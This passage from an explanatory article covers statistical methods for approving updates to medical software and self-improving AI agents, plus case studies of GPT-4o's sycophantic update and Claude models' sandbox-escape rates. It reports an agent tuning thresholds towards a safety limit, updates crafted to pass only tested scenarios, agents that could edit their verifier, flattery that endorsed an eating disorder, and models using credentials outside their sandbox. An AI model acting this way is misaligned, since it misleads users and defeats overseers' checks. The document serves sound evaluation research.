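| No updates | 0 | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0 |
| Reset | 8.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 | 1.18 |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 | 0.06 |
| Count | 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0 |
| Ratios | 0.9 | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0 |

Bio-creep occurred consistently under Reset, which lost about seven percentage points on both measures. The other rules lost about one point or less.

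In the second scenario, the candidates improved for 15 time points and then alternated between declining for ten and improving for ten. Baseline did badly here, approving 42 updates, with up to 6.3 bad approvals expected in a single window. Its sensitivity averaged 0.766 over the whole period, compared with 0.787 for the count policy. Reset averaged 0.791, slightly better than either proposed policy, and made almost no bad approvals. The simple rules therefore fail in different circumstances, and a regulator can't know in advance which ones a developer will create.

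Two more scenarios tested how much the stricter policies limited improvement when most candidates were good. In one, the developer retrained a model on a growing dataset over 40 time points. In the other, over 20 time points, each candidate was four percentage points better than the latest approved version on both measures. The results of approving every candidate show how much improvement was possible.

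| Rule | Updates approved, retraining | Average sensitivity, retraining | Updates approved, large gains | Average sensitivity, large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 38 | 0.922 | 18 | 0.790 |
| Baseline | 21.1 | 0.845 | 16.2 | 0.779 |
| Reset | 3.5 | 0.840 | 3.4 | 0.771 |
| Ratios | 2.5 | 0.825 | 3.0 | 0.757 |
| Count | 2.2 | 0.825 | 3.0 | 0.753 |
| No updates | 0 | 0.574 | 0 | 0.682 |

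The proposed policies refused or delayed most of the good updates. In the retraining scenario, the software caught up because later candidates included the earlier improvements. Its final sensitivity was between 0.95 and 0.96 under every rule that allowed updates. In the other scenario, each candidate built on the latest approved version, so waiting could not lead to a larger gain. Even so, the paper's results table lists a final sensitivity of about 0.80 for every rule that allowed updates, although its text reports a final gap of 4% between Reset and the ratio policy.

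The delay still matters to patients. In the retraining scenario, the software missed 17.5% of cases under the count policy, compared with 7.8% when every update was approved. Most of that increase comes from testing updates at all, since the software missed 16% under Reset.

Feng and colleagues conclude that their two policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. As a possible alternative to full automation, they suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

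### Testing again on the same patients

Both proposed policies require new patients with reliable diagnoses for every test. Reusing one test set is cheaper, but the developer then learns something about those particular patients from each result. Keeping only the changes that pass gradually fits the model to chance features of the test set, so its measured performance rises even if its real performance doesn't.

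*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who deliberately kept changing a model in any direction that won approval. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, each at a 10% error level, and the chance of at least one false approval was 75%. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had in fact fallen by 0.025 on average. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Fifty tests at a 10% error level would produce many false approvals even on fresh data, so reuse isn't the only cause of the 75%.

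The remedy is to tell the developer only whether each candidate passed. The next candidate can then depend on the test data only through a string of yes-or-no answers. Over 15 tests, the developer could submit any of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 candidates, depending on the earlier answers. Dividing a 10% error level among all of them gives a valid guarantee but leaves about 0.0003% for each test.

Two changes make the method more practical. First, when a candidate passes, the method reuses its error level for later candidates. This is safe because the guarantee limits the chance of making *any* false approval. A correct approval uses up none of the allowance, and after a false one the error has already happened, so further ones don't count. Second, the method accounts for how similar the candidates are, since similar models tend to pass or fail together. In the most powerful version, the developer describes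 a planned series of updates in advance, and the tests become less strict the closer the real candidates stay to the plan.

With 800 test cases and 15 tests of mostly good updates, equal division approved an average of two updates, passing on the error level approved 4.5, and the version with a planned series approved 5.5. The final AUC was 0.80 with the planned series and 0.75 with equal division. On real intensive-care data, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure, the methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller.

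### When the patients change

All these guarantees assume that test patients and later patients are independent draws from the same population. In 2019, Feng and colleagues also simulated a population that changed so much that the ranking of the versions kept reversing. The count policy approved candidates that looked better only at certain times. It ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, while the original version, left alone, had 0.77.

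Leaving the original alone isn't safe either, because its performance can also fall as patients and medical practice change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, therefore gave up on counting bad approvals and limited the average loss over the whole period, where a higher loss means worse predictions. The software can also abstain and refer a patient to a human expert, at a fixed cost c. The guarantee is

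expected average loss ≤ c + ε,

where ε is again a margin. It holds for any series of candidates and any changes in the population, including changes that the software itself causes, provided that no change between recent time points and the next can raise a model's expected loss by more than a known amount.

The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to always abstaining. After each batch of patients, it reduces the weight of each strategy according to its loss. If all the other strategies do badly, always abstaining ends up with most of the weight, and its loss never exceeds c.

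This guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones. It allows bad periods if good ones make up for them, and it covers only one measure of performance, so sensitivity could fall while the overall loss stays within the limit. The margin can also be large. In the simulations, Feng set c to the original model's loss and ε to 0.6c, so the average loss could be 60% higher than the original's. Using the method also requires knowing how fast the population can change and having someone see the patients on whom the software abstains.

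In all four simulated settings, the version that combined 12 strategies did at least as well as the best of four fixed strategies, although the best one varied. The results on real data are less clear. Over ten years of intensive-care records, the loss of an unchanged model that predicted deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Feng's method kept the average loss at about 0.08, but approving every update lowered it to 0.075. In predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews, repeated ordinary tests did slightly better than Feng's method. In both cases, a strategy without a guarantee happened to work well, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

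### Does a Bayesian reviewer need a correction?

A frequentist who wants to limit the chance of any false approval in a series has to make each test stricter as the number of candidates grows. This can look like a mistake to a Bayesian, because the evidence about the twentieth candidate may be the same whether the developer tested nineteen others or none. If the prior is right, the posterior guarantee holds however many candidates the reviewer considers.

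A Bayesian can also learn from the series. The developer in the earlier example believed that 10% of updates were bad and required 249 clean trials. If half of the past updates turn out to be bad, the developer should raise the prior probability that the next one is bad to about 50%, which increases the requirement to 980 clean trials. The requirement therefore rises or falls with the share of past updates that were bad, without any separate correction.

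But the posterior guarantee covers one update at a time. If a hospital installs twenty approved updates that each have a 5% chance of being bad, one will be bad on average, and if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one is 64%, the same figure as before. A Bayesian can add up the posterior probabilities that approved updates are bad and stop approving when the sum reaches a limit. This is also an error budget, but it lasts longer because refused candidates use none of it and candidates approved on strong evidence use little.

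The Bayesian argument also depends on the right prior. Since 37% of bad updates pass the 249-trial test, a developer who submits twenty of them will almost certainly get at least one approved. Learning from past updates helps only once someone has found out which of them were bad. Reusing test data causes a similar problem. In the simulation with 50 harmful changes, a reviewer whose prior gave each change a fair chance of helping would probably have made the same mistakes as the uncorrected tests.

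A posterior does not prevent bio-creep either. A reviewer can be 99% sure that each update loses no more than 0.01 of accuracy and still watch accuracy fall from 0.90 to 0.80 over a series of updates. Preventing this requires comparing each candidate with older versions as well as the latest, which neither Bayesian nor frequentist methods do automatically. A Bayesian with a good prior can judge a single update without accounting for the number of others, but still has to limit the risk of the whole series.

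Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, found a way to use Bayesian updating without relying on the prior being right. They add a small formula that adjusts the original model's predictions, or mixes them with those of a retrained model, and update the formula by Bayes' rule as outcomes arrive. They prove that, for any sequence of patients, the average loss exceeds that of the unchanged original by at most a margin chosen in advance. The more weight the prior puts on leaving the original unchanged, the smaller this margin is.

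They tested the method by predicting diagnoses of the lung disease COPD in 108,002 hospital admissions, with the margin set at 5% of the original model's loss. The average AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.924. Retraining without a safeguard did equally well on this measure, but its predicted probabilities were less accurate.

The guarantee again applies to an average, so the software can perform worse than the original for a while. It can also perform worse the whole time for one group of patients, unless the developer runs a separate copy of the method for that group. The proven limit on the excess loss grows with the number of quantities that the formula adjusts, so it guarantees little for an update that changes thousands of them.

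## AI agents that propose their own updates

Under the policies in the last section, each test has to wait for new patients with reliable diagnoses. An AI agent that edits its own prompts, tools and code can propose updates much faster, and it can read each test result before writing the next proposal. Its error budget has to cover an unlimited series of proposed updates, each of which can depend on earlier test results.

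*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proposes a procedure for this situation called *continual validation*. It applies to agents that analyse a study and decide whether to accept a claim, for example that a generic drug is equivalent to the original. The *null hypothesis* is that the claim is false, and the agent should reject it only on strong evidence. The agent's *false-positive rate* is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, and the target is 5%.

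Ordinary-looking changes can sharply raise an agent's false-positive rate. Sun and colleagues cite an agent with a target rate of 10% whose actual rate rose from 8.2% to 78% when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5. Combining sound methods can also raise the rate. Two tests of drug equivalence each had a false-positive rate near 5%, but an analyst that tried the second whenever the first failed had a rate of 5.9%.

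### Freeze, simulate, bound, deploy

Each update goes through six steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, including its model, prompts, tools, code and thresholds.
2. Fix the scenarios. Each one is a full recipe for simulating a study in which the null hypothesis is true, such as 36 volunteers, 10% dropout and a drug exactly at the limit of equivalence. If the candidate uses information that no scenario varies, add scenarios that vary it.
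3. Give the update its share of the error budget.
4. Simulate a fixed number of new datasets in every scenario and run the candidate on them. Every rejection is a false positive.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate in each scenario.
6. Deploy the candidate if every bound is at or below the safety limit. Otherwise keep the current version. Tell the proposer the result either way.

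New data are easy to generate because the simulation makes the null hypothesis true, so nobody has to label them. They are generated only after the candidate is frozen, so the agent can't fit the candidate to them. A stored benchmark doesn't prevent such fitting. A candidate could copy a sound analysis on every stored dataset and reject the null hypothesis on all others. It would pass the benchmark but have a false-positive rate of 100% on new data.

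The safety limit L is slightly below 5% to leave room for a mistaken approval. If the total error budget δ is 0.5%, then L is 0.0452. A sound version produces a false positive in at most a fraction L of such studies, and an unsound one might do so every time, so the chance of a false positive in any future study that follows one of the scenarios is at most

L + (1 − L) × δ = 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005 = 0.05.

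The procedure also runs a fixed reference analysis, a standard test at a stricter level, on the same datasets. If the reference has a known false-positive rate, the validator only has to measure how many rejections the candidate adds or removes. In one setting, a candidate that adds no rejections passes with 1,414 datasets per scenario, while a test without the comparison would need about 28,000. Because the reference never changes, small losses can't build up from one version to the next as they do in bio-creep.

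### Dividing the budget

Sun and colleagues set aside δ₀ = 0.1% for errors in the reference bounds. Update r gets

δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²).

The factor 6/π² makes the shares of infinitely many updates add up to δ − δ₀, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

To prove that the lifetime risk stays at or below δ, suppose update r is bad, meaning that its false-positive rate is above L in at least one scenario. Take the scenario where the rate is highest. The validator fixed the candidate and the scenarios before drawing any data, so this scenario doesn't depend on the test data. To pass, the candidate needs a bound at or below L there, which is below its true rate. If the reference bounds are correct, this has a probability of at most δᵣ, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*),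 so

Pr(any bad update ever passes) ≤ δ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … = δ.

The proof holds however the agent chooses its updates. The validator also doesn't need to divide δᵣ among the scenarios, because a bad candidate is accepted only if it passes in the scenario where it is worst.

The table below gives the shares when δ is 0.5%. The last column gives the number of datasets needed per scenario when a candidate adds no rejections to a reference run at the 4% level.

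| Update | Share of the budget | Total so far | Datasets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243% | 0.243% | 1,414 |
| 2 | 0.061% | 0.304% | 1,678 |
| 3 | 0.027% | 0.331% | 1,833 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 0.346% | 1,943 |
| 5 | 0.010% | 0.356% | 2,028 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.377% | 2,293 |

The thousandth update would need 4,050. Refused updates also use up their shares, because otherwise an agent could resubmit a bad candidate at the same error level until it passed.

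### Two experiments

The first analyst in the experiments decides whether two drugs deliver the same amount of active substance. Its null hypothesis is that the ratio of the two amounts lies outside 0.80 to 1.25, with wider limits for drugs whose effect on the same person varies a lot. The second analyst decides whether a shopping app should launch a new feature after a 14-day trial. Its null hypothesis is that the feature doesn't raise the share of users who buy something.

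The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer of both analysts. In each of ten rounds, it read a performance report and the earlier test results, then changed a setting or wrote a new decision rule. It was told to make the analyst more useful, mainly by increasing its *power*, the chance of accepting a claim that is true. Sun and colleagues ran each of five deployment rules 20 times. They measured power against an "oracle", which had near-exact estimates of every candidate's error rates and power and deployed only valid improvements.

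| Rule | Drug runs over 5% | Highest rate | Power, % of oracle | App runs over 5% | Highest rate | Power, % of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 0.098 | 129 | 12 of 20 | 0.183 | 107 |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 0.098 | 134 | 19 of 20 | 0.817 | 255 |
| Stored benchmark | 4 of 20 | 0.060 | 90 | 0 of 20 | 0.044 | 98 |
| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 0.045 | 52 | 0 of 20 | 0.043 | 80 |
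| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0.045 | 82 | 0 of 20 | 0.044 | 96 |

Continual validation kept every deployed version within the limit and still allowed most of the possible improvement. Twenty runs per analyst are again too few to confirm a lifetime risk of 0.5%, so the evidence for that figure is the proof.

The procedure rarely refused a good update. Of the 81 updates it refused for the drug analyst, 62 were truly above the limit and the other 19 were too close to the limit to classify. For the app analyst, 28 of the 30 refused updates were above the limit and the other two were just below it.

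The improvement test deployed an update if the data gave enough confidence that the analyst's statistical power had risen. An analyst that rejects the null hypothesis more readily gains power but also makes more false positives, so the test favored updates it should have blocked. The worst version of the analyst checked the results every day, looked at several measures and user groups, and recommended a launch if any of them looked good.

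The stored benchmark failed because it lacked relevant scenarios, not because of overfitting. All the bad updates it approved exceeded 5% in scenarios where a drug's variability was near 30%, where the regulatory limits begin to widen, and the benchmark had no such scenarios. Continual validation added them when an update began to use the observed variability. For the app, the benchmark already covered the relevant scenarios and did slightly better than continual validation.

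Learn then Test checked a fixed set of settings before the first update. It was safe, but it could not approve any of the new decision rules that the model wrote, 37 for the drug analyst and 18 for the app.

The model used refusals to improve its proposals. In one run it proposed checking the app's results daily, which the validator refused with a bound of 0.170. It later wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and compensated with a slightly stricter threshold on the last day, which passed with a bound of 0.0416. In several runs the model raised such thresholds in small steps towards the limit. Because every round used new data, it couldn't exploit chance features of earlier datasets.

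These results also show that it would be hard to choose a prior for such an agent. Without validation, 188 of 200 updates to the drug analyst produced a version over 5%, compared with 32 of 198 under continual validation. This is partly because a bad version that stays in place makes the updates built on it bad too. A reviewer who estimated the share of bad updates under one deployment rule could be far off under another.

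### Situations outside the scenarios

Continual validation combines a frequentist guarantee with a worst case over a list of scenarios. This list is the uncertainty set, and the guarantee covers only the scenarios on it.

Sun and colleagues showed how an agent could exploit this. They wrote four updates that behaved exactly like the current version at the study sizes in the scenarios (24, 36 and 48 volunteers) but used looser rules at some or all other sizes. Continual validation deployed all four in each of three runs, and the false-positive rate reached 0.098 at sizes it had not tested.

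The remedy is to draw extra scenarios at random after freezing the candidate. With 113 random scenarios in the first round, rising to 203 in the tenth, the procedure rejected all twelve of these submissions. The guarantee then becomes partly probabilistic. With 99% confidence, every deployed version is within the limit in all the fixed scenarios and in all but 5% of the distribution that supplies the random ones. In ordinary runs, adding the random scenarios reduced power only slightly, from 82% of the oracle's to 79%.

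Testing on random scenarios can't cover a situation that the distribution leaves out. In all the drug scenarios, volunteers' chance of dropping out did not depend on how they had responded to the drug. When it did depend on their response, versions that had passed reached rates of up to 0.058 in the main experiment and 0.065 in the test with the four prepared updates. The starting version also reached 0.059 in one such case, so the updates were not the only cause.

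The method also needs a realistic simulator and an agent that can't distinguish simulated studies from real ones. Running the full drug agent costs about $1.50 per study, or about $750,000 for the 500,000 studies in a single scenario. The validator therefore ran only the decision rule, which is ordinary code. This is valid because the software lets the language model choose among approved steps but not calculate any number that affects the decision. If the validator tests a rule that rejects whenever *any* permitted sequence of steps would reject, the result applies to every language model that might choose the steps. An agent that writes a new analysis for each study would have to be run in full.

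### A certificate instead of a proof

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the change is more useful than continuing unchanged. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical certificate instead of a proof.

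Let U(s) be the average score of version s on a fixed distribution of tasks. At attempt k, the current version is sₖ and the candidate is cₖ. Approval is a mistake if U(cₖ) ≤ U(sₖ), so even a harmless change that brings no improvement counts as an error. The theorem has two conditions:

- If the candidate is no better, the test approves it with probability at most δₖ, given everything that happened before.
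- The levels δ₁, δ₂, … add up to at most δ.

By the same union bound as before, the probability of ever approving a change that isn't an improvement is then at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every approved change raises U and the score never falls, provided that U stays the same and the system changes in no other way. This claim is weaker than Schmidhuber's because it compares two versions on one measure and does not account for how the change affects later self-improvement.

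The agent must not be able to alter the verifier. Wu and colleagues put the scoring program, access to the test data, the certificate code and the budget record in a protected layer. An agent that could edit the scoring program could make any candidate pass, and one that could reset the attempt counter could use the larger first share of the budget repeatedly. A proposal to change the verifier needs a separate argument for its validity. The theorem assumes this separation, so a reviewer has to check the agent's permissions as well as the statistics.

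The main numerical experiment used a program that estimates integrals by dividing an interval into 8 to 64 parts. U was the share of 36 problems that the program solved to within 0.001. Wu and colleagues knew the true value of U for every setting, so they could identify each mistake. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each.

| Rule | Runs with a non-improving change | Final share solved | Comparisons per run |
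|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight sampled problems | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within a lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation on more data eliminated the errors but used about nine times the resources. The lifetime budget had no visible benefit here, since ordinary 5% tests also produced no errors and used slightly fewer resources. Screening alone also produced no errors at a stricter tolerance of 0.0001.

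In a second set of simulations, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were approvals of changes that had no effect, but it also blocked useful changes. When the largest available improvements were small, it approved 0.3 real improvements per run, compared with 1.3 under separate 5% tests.

Wu and colleagues also ran two rounds of self-improvement on an image classifier. The first candidate passed, and accuracy on separate audit images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second scored 0.4 percentage points higher on development data but showed no gain in the confirmation test, so the system kept the current version.

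Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent keeps a general guarantee that it can learn from limited data if and only if the models it could ever reach have bounded complexity. An agent that fits curves and adds another power of x whenever this improves its score has no such bound. Their rule therefore requires each change to improve the validation score by a set margin and stay under a complexity cap. The certificate doesn't need a cap, because it compares two frozen versions on new draws, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will keep finding improvements.

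### Labels only for disagreements

Many updates can't be tested in a simulator, so people have to label real cases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method called DISCERN that reduces the labeling needed. If two versions give the same answer to a request, they are both right or both wrong, so only the requests on which they disagree can make their error rates differ. If they disagree on 1% of requests, their error rates differ by at most one percentage point, whatever the correct answers are.

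The current and candidate versions both run on live requests, and DISCERN tracks their disagreement rate ρ with a confidence sequence. If the upper bound on ρ falls below the tolerance ε, the update passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label a sample of the disagreements until there is enough evidence to conclude either that the candidate's error rate is less than ε above the current version's or that the candidate is worse. The number of labels grows in proportion to ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for a reviewer who labels requests without checking where the versions disagree. With ρ at 10%, ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the theoretical minimums are 53 labels for DISCERN and 530 for the reviewer.

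In replayed tests on 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed with no labels. Those that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every sampled request. The main method works for classifiers and other systems whose answers have a definite score. It doesn't cover free-form text that a person or another model judges, so it can't approve most changes to a chatbot.

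Balachandran divides one error budget over an unlimited series of updates and argues that this rules out bio-creep. But bio-creep can happen even if every verdict is correct, because each approved update can still be worse than the last by almost ε. Requiring each update to be a strict improvement, as Wu and colleagues do, would prevent it.

### What a shrinking budget costs

In all these methods, the evidence needed grows roughly with ln(1/δᵣ), so a share 100 times smaller does not require 100 times as much data. The table compares the schedules using the clean trials from the first section. It shows how many trials a candidate must complete without a failure if the safety limit is again a failure rate of 0.003 and the whole series has an error budget of 5%.

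| Schedule | Update 1 | Update 10 | Update 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each update, no lifetime limit | 998 | 998 | 998 |
| Equal shares for at most 40 updates | 2,225 | 2,225 | 2,225 |
| Shares proportional to 1/r² | 1,163 | 2,696 | 3,619 |
| Shares of 1/[r(r + 1)] | 1,228 | 2,562 | 3,461 |
| Dejavu, all earlier updates approved | 1,459 | 1,192 | 1,156 |
| Dejavu, all earlier updates refused | 1,459 | 2,957 | 3,906 |

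A developer who knows there will be at most 40 updates can give each one an equal share of the total allowed risk. This avoids the strict requirements that declining schedules place on later updates. Declining schedules suit an agent that will keep updating with no planned end.

Tripling the data is inexpensive when it comes from a simulator. Each validation of the drug analyst simulated about 447 million studies and took 18 minutes on one graphics processor. Human labels, patients and robot trials cost far more. As tests get longer, even a good candidate also becomes less likely to finish without a failure. A candidate with a failure rate of 0.001 would complete 2,696 trials without a failure only 7% of the time, so later tests should be even longer and allow a few failures.

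If the amount of evidence per test can't grow, good updates stop passing. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with at most 512 observations, their test would have a 28.7% chance of detecting a small real improvement at a constant 5% error level. Under a lifetime error budget, the chance fell to 4.6% for the tenth test and 1.0% for the fortieth. No test could exceed 14.6% at the tenth attempt. They also prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from one attempt can favour a candidate, and the error levels add up to a finite total, the agent will almost surely approve only finitely many updates. The theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of when the approvals will stop.

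### Reusing the budget after an approval

Dejavu, the method for policies trained in a simulator, can avoid this decline by passing an approved candidate's error level on to the next test. This is safe because only the first false approval counts against the guarantee, as in the medical-software method that reuses test data.

Tangri and Calliess release a new share of the budget each time the current policy changes. Part of that share goes to the first candidate tested against the policy, and the rest is a reserve in case the candidate fails. They have to fix these levels before collecting data, because after a refusal Dejavu tests the next candidate on the same trajectories. The reserve grows if refusals have been common and shrinks if they have been rare.

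If every candidate is approved, the level for each test rises from 25% of the total budget towards about 65%, instead of falling towards zero. The tenth candidate in the table then needs 1,192 clean trials, fewer than half as many as under the declining schedules. After nine refusals, it needs 2,957, slightly more than under either declining schedule. An agent therefore needs fewer trials per test if it submits only well-prepared candidates, and uses up its budget if it submits everything.

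Continual validation doesn't recycle its budget in this way. The same reasoning would probably apply, since its guarantee also concerns whether a bad update ever passes. But its theorem requires the shares to add up to no more than the total budget, so recycling would need a new proof.

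## A language-model update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

A chatbot has no exact error rate like the one Sun and colleagues measured for their AI analysts. Its developer has to choose what to measure, and an update can pass every test but still be bad in a way that none of them measures. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

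### What OpenAI changed and tested

OpenAI explained the episode twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2, 2025. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

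The updated model's sycophancy included validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, as well as complimenting them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded by celebrating the hunger.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because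 users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
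| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable test results and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

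### What each definition would have said

A frequentist test could have approved the update without making any statistical mistake. OpenAI published no figures from its A/B test, so suppose that users compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and that the candidate flatters them in 10% of the pairs. They prefer the flattering answers 80% of the time and the candidate's other answers 51% of the time. The candidate then wins

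0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.51 = 53.9%

of the comparisons, with a 95% lower bound of 51.3%. A reviewer who requires a bound above 50% approves, and is right that users prefer the candidate. If users had preferred it 51% of the time throughout, the bound would have been 48.4% and the update would have failed. The flattery is what gets it through, so a larger test would only have made the approval more certain.

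A Bayesian reviewer could have counted the testers' doubts as evidence. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious behavioral fault, and that testers have vague misgivings about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Misgivings then multiply the odds of a fault by four, which raises its probability from 10% to 31%. By the formula in the first section, releasing the update at 31% makes sense only if a bad release is at most 2.25 times as harmful as a needless delay.

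The reviewer must also consider the A/B test. If faulty updates please users as often as sound ones do, a good result leaves the probability of a fault at 31%. If 90% of sound updates but only 10% of faulty ones get a good result, the probability drops to 4.7%, and a reviewer with a 5% threshold approves. The decision therefore depends on how well an A/B test detects this kind of fault. OpenAI had little history to estimate that from, because it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024.

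A worst-case reviewer who checked every user group and every topic but still used the user's rating as the score would also have approved the update, since flattery can please every group. The reviewer needed a separate limit on flattery itself, and OpenAI knew enough to include one. Listing the right situations to check would have been harder, because OpenAI had not fully recognized how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier.

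### Giving testers a veto

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and by making problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to block launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an "alpha" stage in which volunteers would try some models before release, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its first account also included a plan to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

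The new tests cover a fault that OpenAI now knows about. A veto for testers could catch more kinds of fault, because people can notice one that nobody thought to list. But its error rates are unknown, and it could block many sound updates. With the invented figures above, testers would have misgivings about 195 of every 1,000 updates, and 135 of those would be sound.

### Sampling error and the other two errors

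Let H_use be how often the system causes the harm that the reviewer cares about in real use, and H_test how often it does so under test conditions. Let M be the true rate of whatever the test counts, and M̂ the rate observed in the sample. Then

H_use − M̂ = (H_use − H_test) + (H_test − M) + (M − M̂).

The last bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, provided the developer hasn't tuned the candidate to the same test data. Confidence bounds and posteriors usually deal only with this error. The middle bracket is the difference between the harm and what was measured. For GPT-4o, the A/B test measured approval, which flattery raised. The first bracket is the difference between the test and real use, such as between a short trial and months of conversation.

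All three definitions require the first two brackets to be zero or bounded by other evidence. A worst-case set can cover part of the first bracket, but only for conditions the reviewer thought to include.

### Reading the sandbox figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse. The published safety results include how often each model used credentials or files from outside its *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach.

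The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*. Taking the number as 1,800 and treating the scenarios as independent gives these Wilson intervals:

| Model | Used outside material | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 36.8% to 41.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.2% to 6.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.6% to 4.2% |
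| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4% to 4.0% |

The fall of 36 percentage points from Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance. It justifies the title of Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), but a comparison with Opus 5.5 would not. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.3 points in favor of Mythos 5.2 to 0.9 points against it. Even if both models faced the same scenarios and disagreed on only those four, all four would favor the same model by chance one time in eight. If each model faced a separate sample of scenarios, Anthropic would need about 120,000 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points.

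Whether Mythos 5.2 passes a relative safety limit therefore depends on how much worse than Opus 5.5 the limit allows it to be. A frequentist could conclude that it is at most one point worse, but not that it is at least as good. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that Mythos 5.2 has the lower rate is about 63%, well short of 95%. A worst-case reviewer would need the results for each type of sandbox, not just the average.

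Mythos 5.2 appears to be better than Sonnet 5.5, by between 0.7 and 3.3 points. This conclusion is less secure if many scenarios are variations on a few templates. If the scenarios came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the correction from the first section would make the 1,800 scenarios count as about 950. The difference would still be significant by itself, but not after allowing for all six comparisons among the four models.

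Developers don't always report this uncertainty. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic described a small drop in election-integrity results as within the margin of error, but gave no margin for a small drop in harmless responses to single requests. A drop within the margin of error can still be real, and over many releases such drops can add up to bio-creep.

These figures inform a judgment rather than a fixed rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes how Anthropic decides whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low.

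### Three per cent or thirty

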